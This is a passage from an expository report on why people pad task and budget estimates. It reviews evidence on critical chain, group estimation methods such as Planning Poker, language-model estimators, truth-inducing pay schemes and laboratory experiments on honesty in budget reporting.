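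Many reports of success come from outside the journals. Articles on critical chain mention Harris Semiconductor, Lucent, an Israeli aircraft company and Lockheed Martin's assembly of wings for the F-22 fighter. These organisations are unlikely to all be mistaken about their own results, but companies that gave up on the method have little reason to publicise the fact, and consultants have even less. Failures do occur, and according to Stratton, Lechler and colleagues thought the unfamiliar way of thinking might explain some of them. Trietsch complained in *Why a Critical Path By Any Other Name Would Smell Less Sweet?* that few papers weighed the good and the bad together.

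The organisations that adopt critical chain also differ from those that don't. Raz and colleagues suggested that critical chain had succeeded where project management had been poor, so any disciplined method would have helped. Stratton replied that they offered no evidence for this, and that the growing number of users and his own case suggested otherwise. But the number of users would be just as likely to grow if many organisations had poor project management.

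The timing of adoption can also exaggerate the gains. Suppose a firm's projects overrun by 30 percent on average, with yearly averages ranging from 10 to 50 percent. Managers are most likely to look for a new method after a year of 50 percent overruns. The next year's average will probably be closer to 30 percent whatever they do, and they will credit the new method with the difference. They could see this in a longer record from before the change, which is one reason a comparison with only the previous year is weak.

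Few reports compare the costs of critical chain with its gains. Raz and colleagues noted that the method needs special software and a good deal of training at several levels of the organisation. Grant and Gergely want future studies to count these costs, and to measure cost, quality and customer satisfaction as well as speed.

### Maintenance work and other projects

Both detailed studies describe maintenance in large facilities, and several of the other successes come from manufacturers. Grant and Gergely point out that this work is close to the factory work for which Goldratt developed the theory of constraints. A depot overhauls the same type of aircraft repeatedly, so planners can check a halved estimate against earlier overhauls and soon correct any error, whereas a team building a new product may never do the same task twice.

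Repeated work also makes it easier to find the bottleneck. Critical chain planners stagger projects around it, but Raz and colleagues doubted that most organisations have a steady enough mix of projects for the bottleneck to stay in one place. Stratton reports that Goldratt later accepted this. In the newer guide, planners use a "virtual drum", an artificial limit on the flow of projects, because the real bottleneck is likely to move.

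Critical chain is also harder to use when new tasks emerge during a project. Maintenance crews find unexpected faults, but software and product development teams often discover that they need to build something nobody had planned. Their work also tends to depend on several specialists working together, whereas many accounts of critical chain assume one person or machine per task. The method requires people to start a task as soon as the previous one is finished, and outside contractors may be unable to do this if they are working for another client.

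Critical chain may still work in software and design, but there is much less published evidence for those fields. An aircraft depot achieved a 36 percent reduction, and nobody has tested whether a software manager can expect the same.

### Whether people pad again after the cut

Raz and colleagues also asked what people do once they know that managers will cut their estimates. They might feel less committed to the shorter figure, or ask for more time to begin with, as people do under any manager who regularly cuts estimates.

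Advocates reply that people pad because managers turn estimates into commitments, so the padding should stop when the commitments do. Goldratt's guide also criticises turning estimates into commitments, but because managers then feel uneasy about stepping in early to help. The advocates' reply is sound but incomplete, since the one-sided penalty is the main reason to quote a P90 figure.

Whether critical chain works depends on whether staff believe they won't be blamed for late tasks. At Warner Robins, officials wanted C-130 overhauls to take 30 percent less time, and mechanics who think someone will hold them to that target still have a reason to pad their estimates. Even staff who don't fear blame may have other reasons to pad, such as making time for testing that a customer won't pay for.

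People can also add safety later, in their daily reports of the work remaining. Raz and colleagues questioned why these reports should be any more accurate, or less padded, than the original estimates. A developer who expects to finish in two days can say four. In an organisation with several projects, this may even win the developer help that a more candid colleague doesn't get, because managers give priority and help to the tasks that have used the most buffer.

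Neither side has published good evidence on how often this happens. It may be rare in repeated maintenance work, because managers know roughly how long each job takes and would notice if estimates doubled. In unfamiliar work, managers would have little to compare the estimates with.

An organisation can check its own records for renewed padding. If the halved estimates are true medians, about half of the tasks should overrun them. Suppose a team completes 40 tasks and only four overrun. If the estimates were true medians and the tasks were independent, the chance of so few overruns would be less than one in a million, so the estimates almost certainly still contain padding. People can't hide this by holding finished work until the due date, because a task delivered on time doesn't count as an overrun. But if the manager reprimands anyone over the result instead of using it to shorten the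 shared plan, the next estimates will be even longer.

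## Whether estimating in groups reduces padding

A manager with no similar work to compare an estimate with can ask several people for a figure. If the developer who will do a task asks for 15 days and four colleagues each say about ten, the manager has a reason to ask about the extra five. Software teams often estimate in groups, though usually to improve accuracy rather than to reduce padding.

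A group knows more about the work than one person does. A tester may remember a week of testing that the developer forgot. Individual errors can also cancel out. The Shape of Code's *Delphi and group estimation* (2021) reports that on a project with 13,669 tasks and 47 developers, some people regularly estimated too high and others too low, so a group will probably include both. People who estimate together can also ask each other for reasons. This may matter most for padding, because someone who has added five days for safety may struggle to name the work that would fill them.

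### Delphi, Wideband Delphi and Planning Poker

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began developing the Delphi method in the late 1940s for long-term planning. RAND wanted to avoid the drawbacks of round-table discussion, so the experts never meet. Each gives a moderator an anonymous estimate, and they revise their figures over several rounds until most of them agree.

Barry Boehm, a software engineering researcher, adapted the method for software. In his version, Wideband Delphi, a coordinator still collects the estimates, but the experts meet to talk before the first round and between rounds.

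James Grenning described a quicker method, Planning Poker, in 2002. *Agile Effort Estimation* (Poženel, Fürst and colleagues, 2023) sets out the steps. The product owner, who represents the customer, presents a small piece of work called a user story. The developers discuss it without mentioning figures, then each chooses a numbered card and they all reveal their cards together. The people with the highest and lowest figures explain them, and the team repeats the process until it agrees. Under the rules in Coding Horror's *Let's Play Planning Poker*, the cards run from 0 to 100 with widening gaps, and the product owner may take part but not estimate.

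*Know when to hold 'em, know when to fold 'em* (Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2006) compares the methods by how much anonymity and interaction they allow. The last column of the table is about padding.

| Method | Anonymity | Interaction | What might discourage padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Yes | None | Members can give a low figure without annoying colleagues who padded |
| Wideband Delphi | Limited | Limited | Discussion of the work may expose time that nobody can explain |
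| Planning Poker | None | Open | Members choose a figure before seeing the others, and must justify an unusual one |

Having to justify a figure addresses padding most directly. Revealing the cards together mainly stops people from copying the first figure they hear. Anonymity protects people from pressure, but it also lets a developer ask for a long allowance without being questioned about it.

In Planning Poker, only people with unusual estimates have to explain them. If four of five members pad a ten-day task to about 15 days, the member who honestly said ten has to explain.

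### What averaging can't remove

Suppose five people privately expect a task to take 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 days. The average is 10, so if the task does take 10 days, their errors cancel out. If each person adds 50% before giving a figure, the estimates become 10.5, 13.5, 15, 16.5 and 19.5 days, and the average is 15. The errors still cancel out, but the padding doesn't, because everyone had the same motive to raise their estimate.

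Asking more people wouldn't help. If individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of s days, the random error in the average of n estimates has a standard deviation of s/√n. When s is two days, that is 0.9 days for five people and 0.2 days for 100, but the five days of padding remain however many people are asked. A manager who saw 100 estimates averaging almost exactly 15 days might be very confident in a figure that was 50 percent too high.

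Averaging works better when only one person has a reason to pad. Suppose the person who will do the work expects it to take ten days but asks for 15, while the other four give honest estimates of 7, 9, 11 and 13. The average and the median are both 11, so combining the estimates removes four of the five added days before anyone has asked for an explanation. A manager who wants less padding should therefore consider who is in the group at least as carefully as which method it uses.

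Many teams estimate in story points instead of days. Story points measure a task's size relative to other tasks. The team then forecasts from its velocity, the number of points it completes in each sprint, a fixed period of perhaps two weeks. If a team has 40 points of work left and completes 10 per sprint, it expects to need four sprints. If it had always inflated its points by half, it would have 60 points left but complete 15 per sprint, so the forecast would still be four sprints.

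Steady padding of this kind doesn't harm the forecast as long as the team works at the same speed. But if the team starts inflating its points halfway through the project, the manager will divide 60 points by the old velocity of ten and expect six sprints. A manager who praises teams for high velocity also gives them a reason to keep inflating.

### An experiment with group discussion

Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen tested group discussion at a Norwegian web-development company with about 70 employees. The experiment appears in Moløkken-Østvold's thesis, *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (2004). Twenty professionals spent 45 to 60 minutes estimating the effort needed to build a website for a technical encyclopaedia. They then formed five groups, each with a sales manager, a project manager, a user analyst and a programmer, and had about an hour to agree on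 a figure. The company was already building the website, which eventually took 2,365 hours.

| Group | Individual estimates (hours) | Average of the four | Group's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200, 960, 1,500, 960 | 1,155 | 1,100 |
| B | 1,550, 1,820, 1,140, 585 | 1,274 | 1,500 |
| C | 1,850, 300, 1,260, 220 | 908 | 1,550 |
| D | 547, 914, 620, 660 | 685 | 1,339 |
| E | 2,286, 984, 1,500, 900 | 1,418 | 2,251 |

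The groups' estimates averaged 1,548 hours, 42 percent more than the individual average of 1,088 and closer to the real figure. Group D's estimate was well above any of its members' own estimates, so the group must have done more than compromise. Five participants said their own figures were lower mainly because they had forgotten activities, and some groups identified activities that no member had listed alone.

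Most people stayed close to the group's figure when asked for their own opinion afterwards, which suggests the discussion had persuaded them. One programmer still said 220 hours. Nobody estimated twice alone, so some of the increase may have come from having a second hour to think.

The participants had little reason to pad. They knew they were in an experiment, and the researchers asked for the most likely effort and told them nobody had chosen a team for the project. The groups corrected optimism by raising the estimates. If the individual estimates had been padded, a discussion that added 42 percent would have made them less accurate.

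### Studies of Planning Poker

Moløkken-Østvold, Haugen and Benestad (2008), in *Using Planning Poker for Combining Expert Estimates in Software Projects*, studied a small Norwegian team that estimated its own work over four two-week sprints. The team used Planning Poker for half of its tasks, and for the other half, the developer who would do the task estimated it alone.

According to Chuniversiteit's summary, *Using planning poker for combining expert estimates in software projects*, the groups' agreed estimates were less optimistic and slightly more accurate than the average of their members' first figures. But developers who estimated alone were about as accurate as the group. *Combining Estimates With Planning Poker* (Moløkken-Østvold and Haugen, 2007) reports that the typical task took exactly as long as estimated under both methods. This may be partly because people fitted the work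 to the estimate.

The Planning Poker tasks took twice as long as the others at the median, and some overran. Developers also deleted twice as many control statements in those tasks, a sign that they were simplifying the code. The discussion may have uncovered work that was worth doing, or a longer estimate may have left room for polishing. The researchers assigned tasks at random, so the group may also have got harder ones by chance. The overruns at least suggest that the team hadn't given itself plenty of spare time.

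A British team studied by Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold finished tasks early more often with Planning Poker. The team estimated through ordinary discussion for two releases, then used Planning Poker for two. The typical task was on target with both methods, but estimates exceeded the actual time by an average of 26 percent with Planning Poker and 8 percent without it. The researchers wondered whether the team was overestimating or had started finishing sooner. The difference could be padding, but the team used Planning Poker in the later releases, when the developers knew the system better and may have worked faster than they expected.

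Experience seems to affect the results. Mahnič and Hovelja (*On using planning poker for estimating user stories*, 2012) had 13 student teams build the same student records system, and compared estimates from ten of the teams with those of a group of experts. The students' estimates were too optimistic, and Planning Poker made them more so. The experts' agreed estimates were much closer to the actual effort and tended to be more accurate than the average of their individual estimates.

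Poženel and colleagues asked whether so much discussion is necessary. They had 29 students in eight teams estimate the same stories with Planning Poker and two quicker methods, the Bucket System and Affinity Estimation. In both quicker methods, members silently sort most of the stories by size, then discuss the ones they disagree about. The median error, measured against the smaller of the estimate and the actual effort, was 71 percent for both Planning Poker and the Bucket System. Affinity Estimation was slightly less accurate. Planning Poker sessions took 27 minutes, compared with about 16 for the other methods. However, each team used all three methods on the same stories, so its later estimates may have repeated its first ones.

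### Why some groups become more optimistic

Psychologists have mostly found that discussion makes estimates even more optimistic. In *Collaborative planning and prediction*, Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005) asked people to predict when they would finish group tasks, from short laboratory exercises to real projects. Predictions made through discussion were more optimistic than individual ones because the groups concentrated on what would help them succeed. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the researchers suggested collecting individual forecasts and combining them instead.

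*The planning fallacy and group predictions* (Messervey, 2002) reports one exception. People overestimated how long they would take to complete an unfamiliar puzzle together. In a second study, Messervey told participants how long earlier groups had taken and paid them to finish quickly. These participants tended to underestimate their time, and discussion made their estimates even more optimistic.

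The Norwegian groups may have avoided this problem because each member did a different job and noticed different tasks. Students with similar knowledge are less likely to notice tasks the others have forgotten. Such a group would avoid the extra optimism by combining individual forecasts without discussion, but then its members couldn't question a padded figure.

None of these studies shows whether groups pad less. They compare group estimates with individual ones or with the actual work, and a higher estimate could reflect either padding or a better understanding of the task. To test for padding, researchers could collect a private forecast from each participant, tell half of them that they would lose money for finishing late, and then have some people in each half submit an estimate alone and others submit one as a group. If groups reduce padding, the penalty should widen the gap between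 private and submitted figures less for groups than for individuals.

### Pressure within the group

Members of a group may change their figures for reasons that have nothing to do with the work. Chuniversiteit attributes the rise in estimates in the Norwegian study of Planning Poker mostly to new information, but partly to pressure from senior colleagues and a wish to agree. According to *Planning poker* (University of St Andrews, 2015), when most members choose 8 and one chooses 5, the one who chose 5 often says she is happy to go with the rest. If hers was the only honest figure, the team has raised it by 60 percent without discussing why.

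The first figures also limit how far discussion can move an estimate. Participants in the Norwegian study often raised their estimates by an hour or to the next card, but the final figure was rarely far from the average of the first ones. If everyone had padded in the first round, most of the padding would probably have remained. Wiese adds that some teams have dropped Planning Poker or use it half-heartedly, and that in some teams the product owner gives the first figure, which then becomes an anchor.

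A leader can also push an estimate down after everyone has revealed theirs. In the Brazilian team that cut an estimate from nine days to eight, the tester gave up a day of testing only after hearing the leader's doubts, so revealing the estimates at the same time would have made no difference.

Estimating in groups can also encourage padding. If managers judge the whole team by whether it meets its dates, everyone on it gains from a comfortable estimate, so the people best able to challenge a padded figure have little reason to. Cardella and Depew found that workers judged as a group held back very little output unless they could communicate, and an estimation meeting lets team members do that. The team can pad an estimate without anyone openly proposing it, if members ask what might go wrong but not what might go well.

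Wanting to make a good impression could lead people to give shorter or longer estimates. The Psychologist suggests that people in groups may give optimistic predictions to seem positive to their teammates. In a team that shares the blame for late work, people may instead support a longer estimate to seem like good teammates.

### Estimators who won't do the work

An organisation could ask people who won't do the work to estimate it, since they gain nothing from extra time. Moløkken-Østvold notes that a separate estimation group may be less subject to personal and political bias and may improve with practice, though only a large organisation can afford one. But people who expect to do the work usually know it better and have more reason to analyse it carefully. He cites a study by Jørgensen in which estimates were more accurate when the estimator took part in the development.

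In the 2004 experiment, where the estimates were not promises, programmers gave the lowest estimates of the four roles. The five programmers averaged 665 hours, and the five sales managers averaged 1,487. A manager who brings in outsiders to counter developers' padding may therefore get higher estimates from them.

Outsiders may overestimate too, as the students in Buehler, Griffin and Ross's study did when they predicted for someone else. Outsiders can also have their own interests. A sales manager, for example, may want a low figure to win the contract.

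Strangers have no such interests, but they know very little about the work. The Shape of Code describes a study in which Alhamed and Storer paid online workers to estimate 30 issues from open-source software projects using a form of Planning Poker. Only 321 of the 506 estimates passed a quality check, which rejected answers for faults such as poor justification.

A developer from another team is probably a better choice than a stranger. They could estimate the task before hearing the figure from the person who will do it, and the two could then discuss the difference. If the outsider says 10 days and the person doing the work says 15, that person might point to a troublesome module that the outsider didn't know about. Even if the gap goes unexplained, the manager can't be sure that the extra five days are padding. Always using the lower figure would encourage more padding, as any routine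 cut does.

### Language models as estimators

A language model can also provide an outside estimate, and nobody will blame it if the work is late. Bui, Dam and Hoda (2025) tested this in *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation*, using Planning Poker sessions with three developers, two model-based agents and a human product owner. One agent acted as a front-end developer and the other as a back-end developer. Both could explain their figures in a chat and revise them after seeing everyone else's. Eight of the 12 human participants agreed that the agents helped the group reach consensus efficiently, but only four thought an agent could replace an expert.

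The sessions didn't measure accuracy, which Bui and colleagues tested separately with a small 2024 model they trained on past stories from four open-source projects. The model did better than earlier methods on three of the four. On one project, where the average story was 3.9 points, training reduced its average error from 7.4 points to 1.2.

These errors are measured against the teams' own story points, not against the time the work took. If a team regularly estimates 15 days for a 10-day task, a model trained on its estimates will learn to predict 15 and will score well. Training on actual times would help, but only if people hadn't stretched the work to fill the allowance.

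*Agile Story-Point Estimation* (2026) examines a method in which a model, instead of a group, estimates each story from similar past ones. This would save a lot of time on a large project. The paper cites a calculation that Planning Poker for the Linux kernel would take about six months. But the developers would lose the discussion in which they find missing tasks and question each other's figures.

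*Governed Human-AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes keeping both the group's judgement and the model's forecast, using the first as an independent check on the second and investigating any large difference. To use this against padding, a team would need a model trained on honest records of finished work. Members would also have to choose their figures before seeing the model's, or they may simply adopt its estimate, since people can rely too heavily on AI advice. A model given the group's figures first could be influenced in a similar way. Bui and colleagues instructed their agents to consider the other participants' estimates after the first round, so a padded consensus could have raised the agents' figures too.

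## Whether pay schemes and honesty norms reduce padding

A manager who can't tell from other people's estimates whether a figure is honest can try to reward honesty through pay or rely on people's dislike of lying. Accounting researchers have tested both approaches in laboratories since the 1980s. They mostly study budgetary slack, the gap between what someone requests or promises and what they privately expect to need or achieve. Padding a task estimate creates the same kind of gap, measured in days.

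### A pay rule that rewards the honest figure

In 1971 the Soviet government began to change how it paid bonuses to enterprises. Under the old rules, managers earned a bonus for beating an output target, so they tried to convince planners that they could produce very little. Weitzman analysed the new scheme in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976). Planners proposed a tentative target and a bonus, and the enterprise could choose a different target. A higher target brought a larger bonus. The enterprise also gained a small amount for each unit it produced above its chosen target, and lost a larger amount for each unit below it.

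The same rule works for durations. Suppose a developer's pay falls by b for each day promised, rises by a for each day early and falls by c for each day late, where a < b < c. A developer who knows that a job will take exactly ten days earns the most by honestly promising ten. If a, b and c are 1, 2 and 3, that promise costs the developer 20. Promising 11 days costs 21, which is 22 for the promise minus 1 for finishing early. Promising nine also costs 21, which is 18 for the promise plus 3 for finishing late.

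If the duration is uncertain, the reasoning is the same as for a simple lateness penalty, except that each extra day promised now costs b. That day earns a if the work was going to fit the shorter promise, and saves c if it was going to overrun. With F(q) again the chance of finishing within q days, a longer promise pays as long as a × F(q) + c × (1 − F(q)) is larger than b, and the best promise is the one at which the two are equal:

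F(q) = (c − b) / (c − a)

Rates of 1, 2 and 3 give 1/2, so the developer should promise the median, which is 10 days for the example task. Rates of 1, 2 and 6 give 4/5, so the developer should promise the P80, which is 15.2 days. The table shows how much the developer would lose on average from a fixed starting sum.

| Promise | Average deduction at rates 1, 2 and 3 | Average deduction at rates 1, 2 and 6 |
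|---|---|---|
| 10.0 days (P50) | 27.0 | 35.5 |
| 15.2 days (P80) | 28.8 | 32.1 |
| 19.0 days (P90) | 31.4 | 33.1 |

A manager can therefore decide which percentile to pay for, but the reward for quoting it precisely is small. A developer who quotes P80 when the rates make the median the best promise adds 5.2 days and loses only 1.8 in pay, less than the price of one promised day. Raising all three rates in proportion would increase the loss from padding without changing the best promise.

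Unlike an ordinary lateness penalty, Weitzman's rule reduces pay for every day promised. It also always pays extra for finishing early, whereas people in Lorko and colleagues' experiment who were paid only for accuracy could gain by slowing down to match their estimates.

Weitzman thought the rates should match what each day is worth to the organisation. For a project, b would be the value of promising to finish a day earlier, which lets others plan around the earlier date. Finishing a day earlier than promised (a) is usually worth less than that, and finishing a day late (c) usually does more harm. Soviet standards required c to be at least 30 percent above b, and a at least 30 percent below it, but Weitzman saw no evidence that planners had seriously analysed what the rates should be.

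### Risk, effort and later targets

The formula assumes a developer who cares only about average pay. Weitzman showed that someone who dislikes risk will make a more cautious promise. If a manager offers rates of 1, 2 and 3, one developer may promise 10 days while another, who has the same expectations about the work but can't afford a month of low pay, promises 13. The manager can't tell which percentile each promise represents without knowing how each developer feels about risk.

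The best promise also depends on whether the developer can work overtime. Suppose the rates are 1, 2 and 6, but the developer can make up a lost day with overtime that feels like a loss of 4. The developer would then work late rather than take the penalty of 6, so 4 replaces 6 in the formula. The best promise falls from the 80th percentile to the 67th, or 12.4 days. Every job finishes by its promised date, but one in three does so only because of overtime. That may suit a customer who needs a firm date, but the work will look more predictable in the records than it is.

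The Soviet rule also started from a tentative target, and the project version needs a similar starting allowance. The allowance doesn't affect which promise is best for the developer, but a larger one raises their pay, so a developer who no longer has a reason to pad the promise still has one to pad the allowance. At a rate of 2 per day, a developer who persuades the manager to start from 20 days instead of 15 receives 10 more for the same promise and the same work.

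Soviet planners intended to fix the rates and tentative targets for five years, so that a good result couldn't immediately lead to a harder target. Weitzman expected this to weaken the ratchet effect but not remove it. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977), a comment on Weitzman's article, began to analyse what happens when planners revise targets after seeing results. According to Grigoriadis's university slides, *Lecture I*, the scheme failed in practice because planners raised targets after good results. Confusion may have contributed, since Weitzman had already seen reports that some enterprises struggled to understand the procedure.

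### Testing truth-inducing pay

Most of the experiments resemble Antle and Eppen's budgeting model. A participant plays a subordinate who has private information about costs or output, and researchers change the pay rule, or what the superior knows, and measure the slack.

Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988), in *Participative Budgeting*, had participants help set their own budgets for a production task. Some worked under a truth-inducing pay scheme and others under one that rewarded slack. Slack was significantly lower under the truth-inducing scheme when the superior didn't know what the subordinate could produce, but the pay scheme made no significant difference when the superior did know.

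A pay rule like Weitzman's may therefore add little where managers already have a fair idea of how long the work takes. Managers often have some idea of the slack in budgets. *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization* (Schatzberg and Stevens, 2008) cites a 1973 study by Onsi in which 80 percent of middle managers said they bargained for slack, and top managers had at least a "ballpark" idea of how much there was. The rule can help more with unfamiliar work, but a developer's dislike of risk will also lengthen the promise most there.

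Waller (1988) studied truth-inducing pay and attitudes to risk together in *Slack in participative budgeting*. According to *Risk Preferences in Participative Budgeting* (1992), that experiment and an earlier one by Young (1985) provided preliminary evidence that risk-averse workers create more slack than risk-neutral ones.

Chow, Cooper and Haddad (1991) extended the research from a single period to several and studied pay schemes together with ratchets. Later researchers cite their experiment, along with Young's and Waller's, as one whose participants departed significantly from strict self-interest.

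### How honest people are when lying pays

Evans and colleagues (2001) studied how honestly people report costs when they have almost no reason to do so except a preference for honesty. In their "trust contract", headquarters approves any plausible budget and never learns the true cost, and the manager keeps the surplus. Many participants asked for less than the maximum, though often for more than the true cost. Later researchers score such requests from 0 (the largest possible exaggeration) to 1 (the truth).

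In *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) used this contract to test whether people lie more when a colleague benefits too. Students acting as managers reported costs of up to 6,000 units of an experimental currency. Some kept the whole surplus, while others split it equally with an assistant. The researchers adjusted the exchange rate so that a given exaggeration earned the manager the same money in both cases. Honesty averaged 0.19 when managers kept the whole surplus and 0.10 when they shared it. Whether the assistant could see the lie made no clear difference.

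Of the 44 managers who shared, 43 believed that their assistant wanted an inflated budget, but many of the assistants may not have wanted one. In a second experiment, 45 assistants stated their preference on an 11-point scale. Seventeen chose the most honest answer, and none chose the most dishonest. Some may have wanted to look good, but their answers still affected the managers. Honesty averaged 0.62 among managers who saw that their assistant wanted an honest report, compared with 0.25 among those who saw no preference. A team member who disapproves of padding could therefore reduce it by saying so.

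Seeing colleagues' reports can make people less honest. In Plähn's *The Influence of Peers on Managerial Honesty in Participative Budgeting* (2024), 126 people with management experience acted as division managers in groups of three, over ten rounds. Honesty averaged 0.73 when nobody could see the others' reports and 0.50 when everybody could. Plähn argues that people copy a dishonest colleague more readily than an honest one because honest reporting costs them money.

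In other groups, members could also punish each other. They could pay a smaller sum to take away a tenth of a colleague's pay, and the penalty came with a message stating what an honest report would have been. Participants punished less honest colleagues 44 percent of the time, though they gained nothing by it, and honesty averaged 0.61. The improvement from 0.50 is uncertain because a simple comparison gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.09 and treated the 84 people as independent, although they had influenced each other in only 28 groups.

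Suppose a worker knows that a job will take ten days and that the manager would approve up to 19. An honesty score of 0.19 then means the worker requests 17.3 days.

| Participants | Situation | Honesty | Equivalent request (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, six rounds | Manager keeps the surplus | 0.19 | 17.3 |
| Students, six rounds | Manager shares it with an assistant | 0.10 | 18.1 |
| Students, one round | Shared, assistant's preference unknown | 0.25 | 16.8 |
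| Students, one round | Shared, assistant prefers inflation | 0.23 | 16.9 |
| Students, one round | Shared, assistant prefers honesty | 0.62 | 13.4 |
| Experienced managers, ten rounds | Reports hidden from colleagues | 0.73 | 12.4 |
| Experienced managers, ten rounds | Reports visible | 0.50 | 14.5 |
| Experienced managers, ten rounds | Reports visible, punishment possible | 0.61 | 13.5 |

The differences within each experiment are more reliable than the levels of honesty. The two student experiments had nearly the same set-up when managers shared the surplus and didn't know the assistant's wishes, yet honesty was 0.09 in one (among managers whose assistants couldn't see the lie) and 0.25 in the other. Nobody could use such figures to work out how many days a particular team has added to its estimates.

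### Rejecting a budget and asking for the truth

Most real managers can refuse a request, and Schatzberg and Stevens tested whether that power reduces padding. In their experiment, MBA students played producers who set their own output targets and earned a bonus for anything above them, so the most profitable target was zero. When the manager had to accept the target, slack averaged 82 percent of expected output, and 91 percent once the producers had some experience. When the manager could reject it, the averages were 38 and 40 percent.

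The threat was serious because managers rejected about a third of the targets, and both people then received 50 cents, often less than the producer would have earned otherwise. A project manager who rejects an estimate will usually ask for another instead of cancelling the work, so a developer risks much less by starting high than the producer did.

Schatzberg and Stevens also argue that managers shouldn't remove all slack, because those who allowed more of it expected and received more effort in return. Part of this link comes from how they measured slack. They divided the gap between expected output and the target by expected output, which was six units with low effort and eight with high effort. The same target of four therefore counts as 33 percent slack if the manager expects low effort and 50 percent if the manager expects high effort. Producers also chose high effort about a third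 of the time when managers could not reject anything. Producers may still repay generosity with effort, but this experiment is weak evidence of how much.

Managers can also change how they ask for a budget. In an experiment by Douthit and Stevens, every superior could reject a subordinate's budget. Some subordinates had to state the project's cost as a fact. Others offered the superior a share of the profit, which had the same financial effect but couldn't be a lie. Those who had to state the cost took 41 percent of the available slack, compared with 61 percent for those who made an offer. Superiors earned an average profit of 49 experimental dollars when subordinates stated the cost and 30 when they made an offer.

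An earlier experiment by Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008) found no such effect when superiors could reject budgets. Participants seemed to treat the request as a negotiation instead of a question of honesty. Douthit and Stevens suspected that participants were also thinking about a fair split, because they could see what the superior would earn. When Douthit and Stevens made the superior's pay visible in their own experiment, the effect shrank, with slack falling only from 56 to 49 percent. Few developers know how much their manager gains from a shorter schedule, so the larger effect, found when pay was hidden, may be the better guide to ordinary work.

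In a follow-up experiment, superiors also set the subordinates' salaries. Better-paid subordinates took less slack, but the savings didn't cover the higher salaries. Superiors were more likely to reject a budget of a given size when the subordinate had stated it as a fact, which suggests they were willing to lose money to punish a suspected lie.

### An experiment with Polish controllers

Students playing for a few dollars have less at stake than professionals. Maruszewska and Nowak (2025), in *The effect of stakeholder type and non-monetary incentive*, asked 267 accounting practitioners in Poland to imagine they were controllers, the staff who prepare and update budgets. Depending on the version of the scenario, the latest figures would disappoint the parent company, investors or production workers. The controller could accept an amended budget that would please that group but didn't reflect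 the truth.

About half of the participants also read that they were waiting for a pay rise and wanted nobody to object to their work. This raised average willingness to accept the false budget from roughly 2.5 to 2.8 on a five-point scale and explained about 3 percent of the variation in answers. It made no significant difference which group wanted the change. More than half of the participants considered the change unethical.

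The amended budget understated costs, which is the reverse of padding, although Maruszewska and Nowak call this budgetary slack. Their results are evidence that personal pressure makes professionals slightly more willing to misstate a budget. The scenario was also hypothetical, so nobody gained or lost anything by their answer.

### From budgets to task durations

In most of the honesty experiments, the participant knows the exact cost, so reporting a higher one is a lie. A developer rarely knows how long a task will take, and can quote a cautious figure without saying anything false. Church and colleagues cite research by Hsee in which people playing a house appraiser biased their valuation more readily when the evidence was mixed. Honesty norms will probably restrain padding less in time estimates than in laboratory budgets.

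Managers can recover some of the effect of honesty norms by asking for an estimate at a specific percentile, because a developer would then have to lie to give a safer figure. An answer to "When can you deliver?" is more like an offer, as were the profit shares in Douthit and Stevens' experiment.

The form of the reward also matters. In *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty* (Church, Kuang and Liu, 2019), 81 students requested material for a factory, either in dollars or in pounds of steel at a dollar a pound. When they received the surplus directly in cash, honesty averaged 0.07 for requests in dollars and 0.26 for requests in pounds, apparently because thinking about money made people more self-interested. When they instead received tokens that they exchanged for cash a few minutes later, honesty was 0.12 for both kinds of request. The study didn't test estimates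 in days, but people who pad those usually benefit indirectly too, through less pressure or a better reputation, so on this evidence their honesty may be closer to 0.12 than to 0.26.

Padding is also easier to justify when it helps other people, as it sometimes did in the software teams that Matsubara and colleagues studied. Church, Hannan and Kuang's participants lied more when a stranger would get half the surplus, and a developer who pads an estimate to protect a week of testing has a much better excuse than they did.

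Pay rules have limited reach because few developers are paid by a formula. Their managers usually consider delivery dates along with many other things in an annual review. Even with a formula, people will respond to how much they think lateness will harm them. Suppose the official rates are 1, 2 and 3, but a developer believes that each late day also does 8 units of harm to their reputation. The effective penalty is then 11, the formula gives (11 − 2)/(11 − 1), and the best promise moves from the median to P90. The manager thinks the scheme is producing the median figure of ten days, but the developer quotes 19. A formula that rewards speed also gives people a reason to skip testing, so the manager would need a separate check on quality.

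Finally, a truth-inducing scheme can only get people to report what they believe. If a developer thinks a task's median is eight days when it is ten, the honest promise at rates of 1, 2 and 3 is eight days, which is too short. Repeated deductions might teach the developer to allow more time. But Buehler and colleagues' students tended to blame each missed prediction on something temporary, and a developer who does the same will keep losing pay without changing the forecast.
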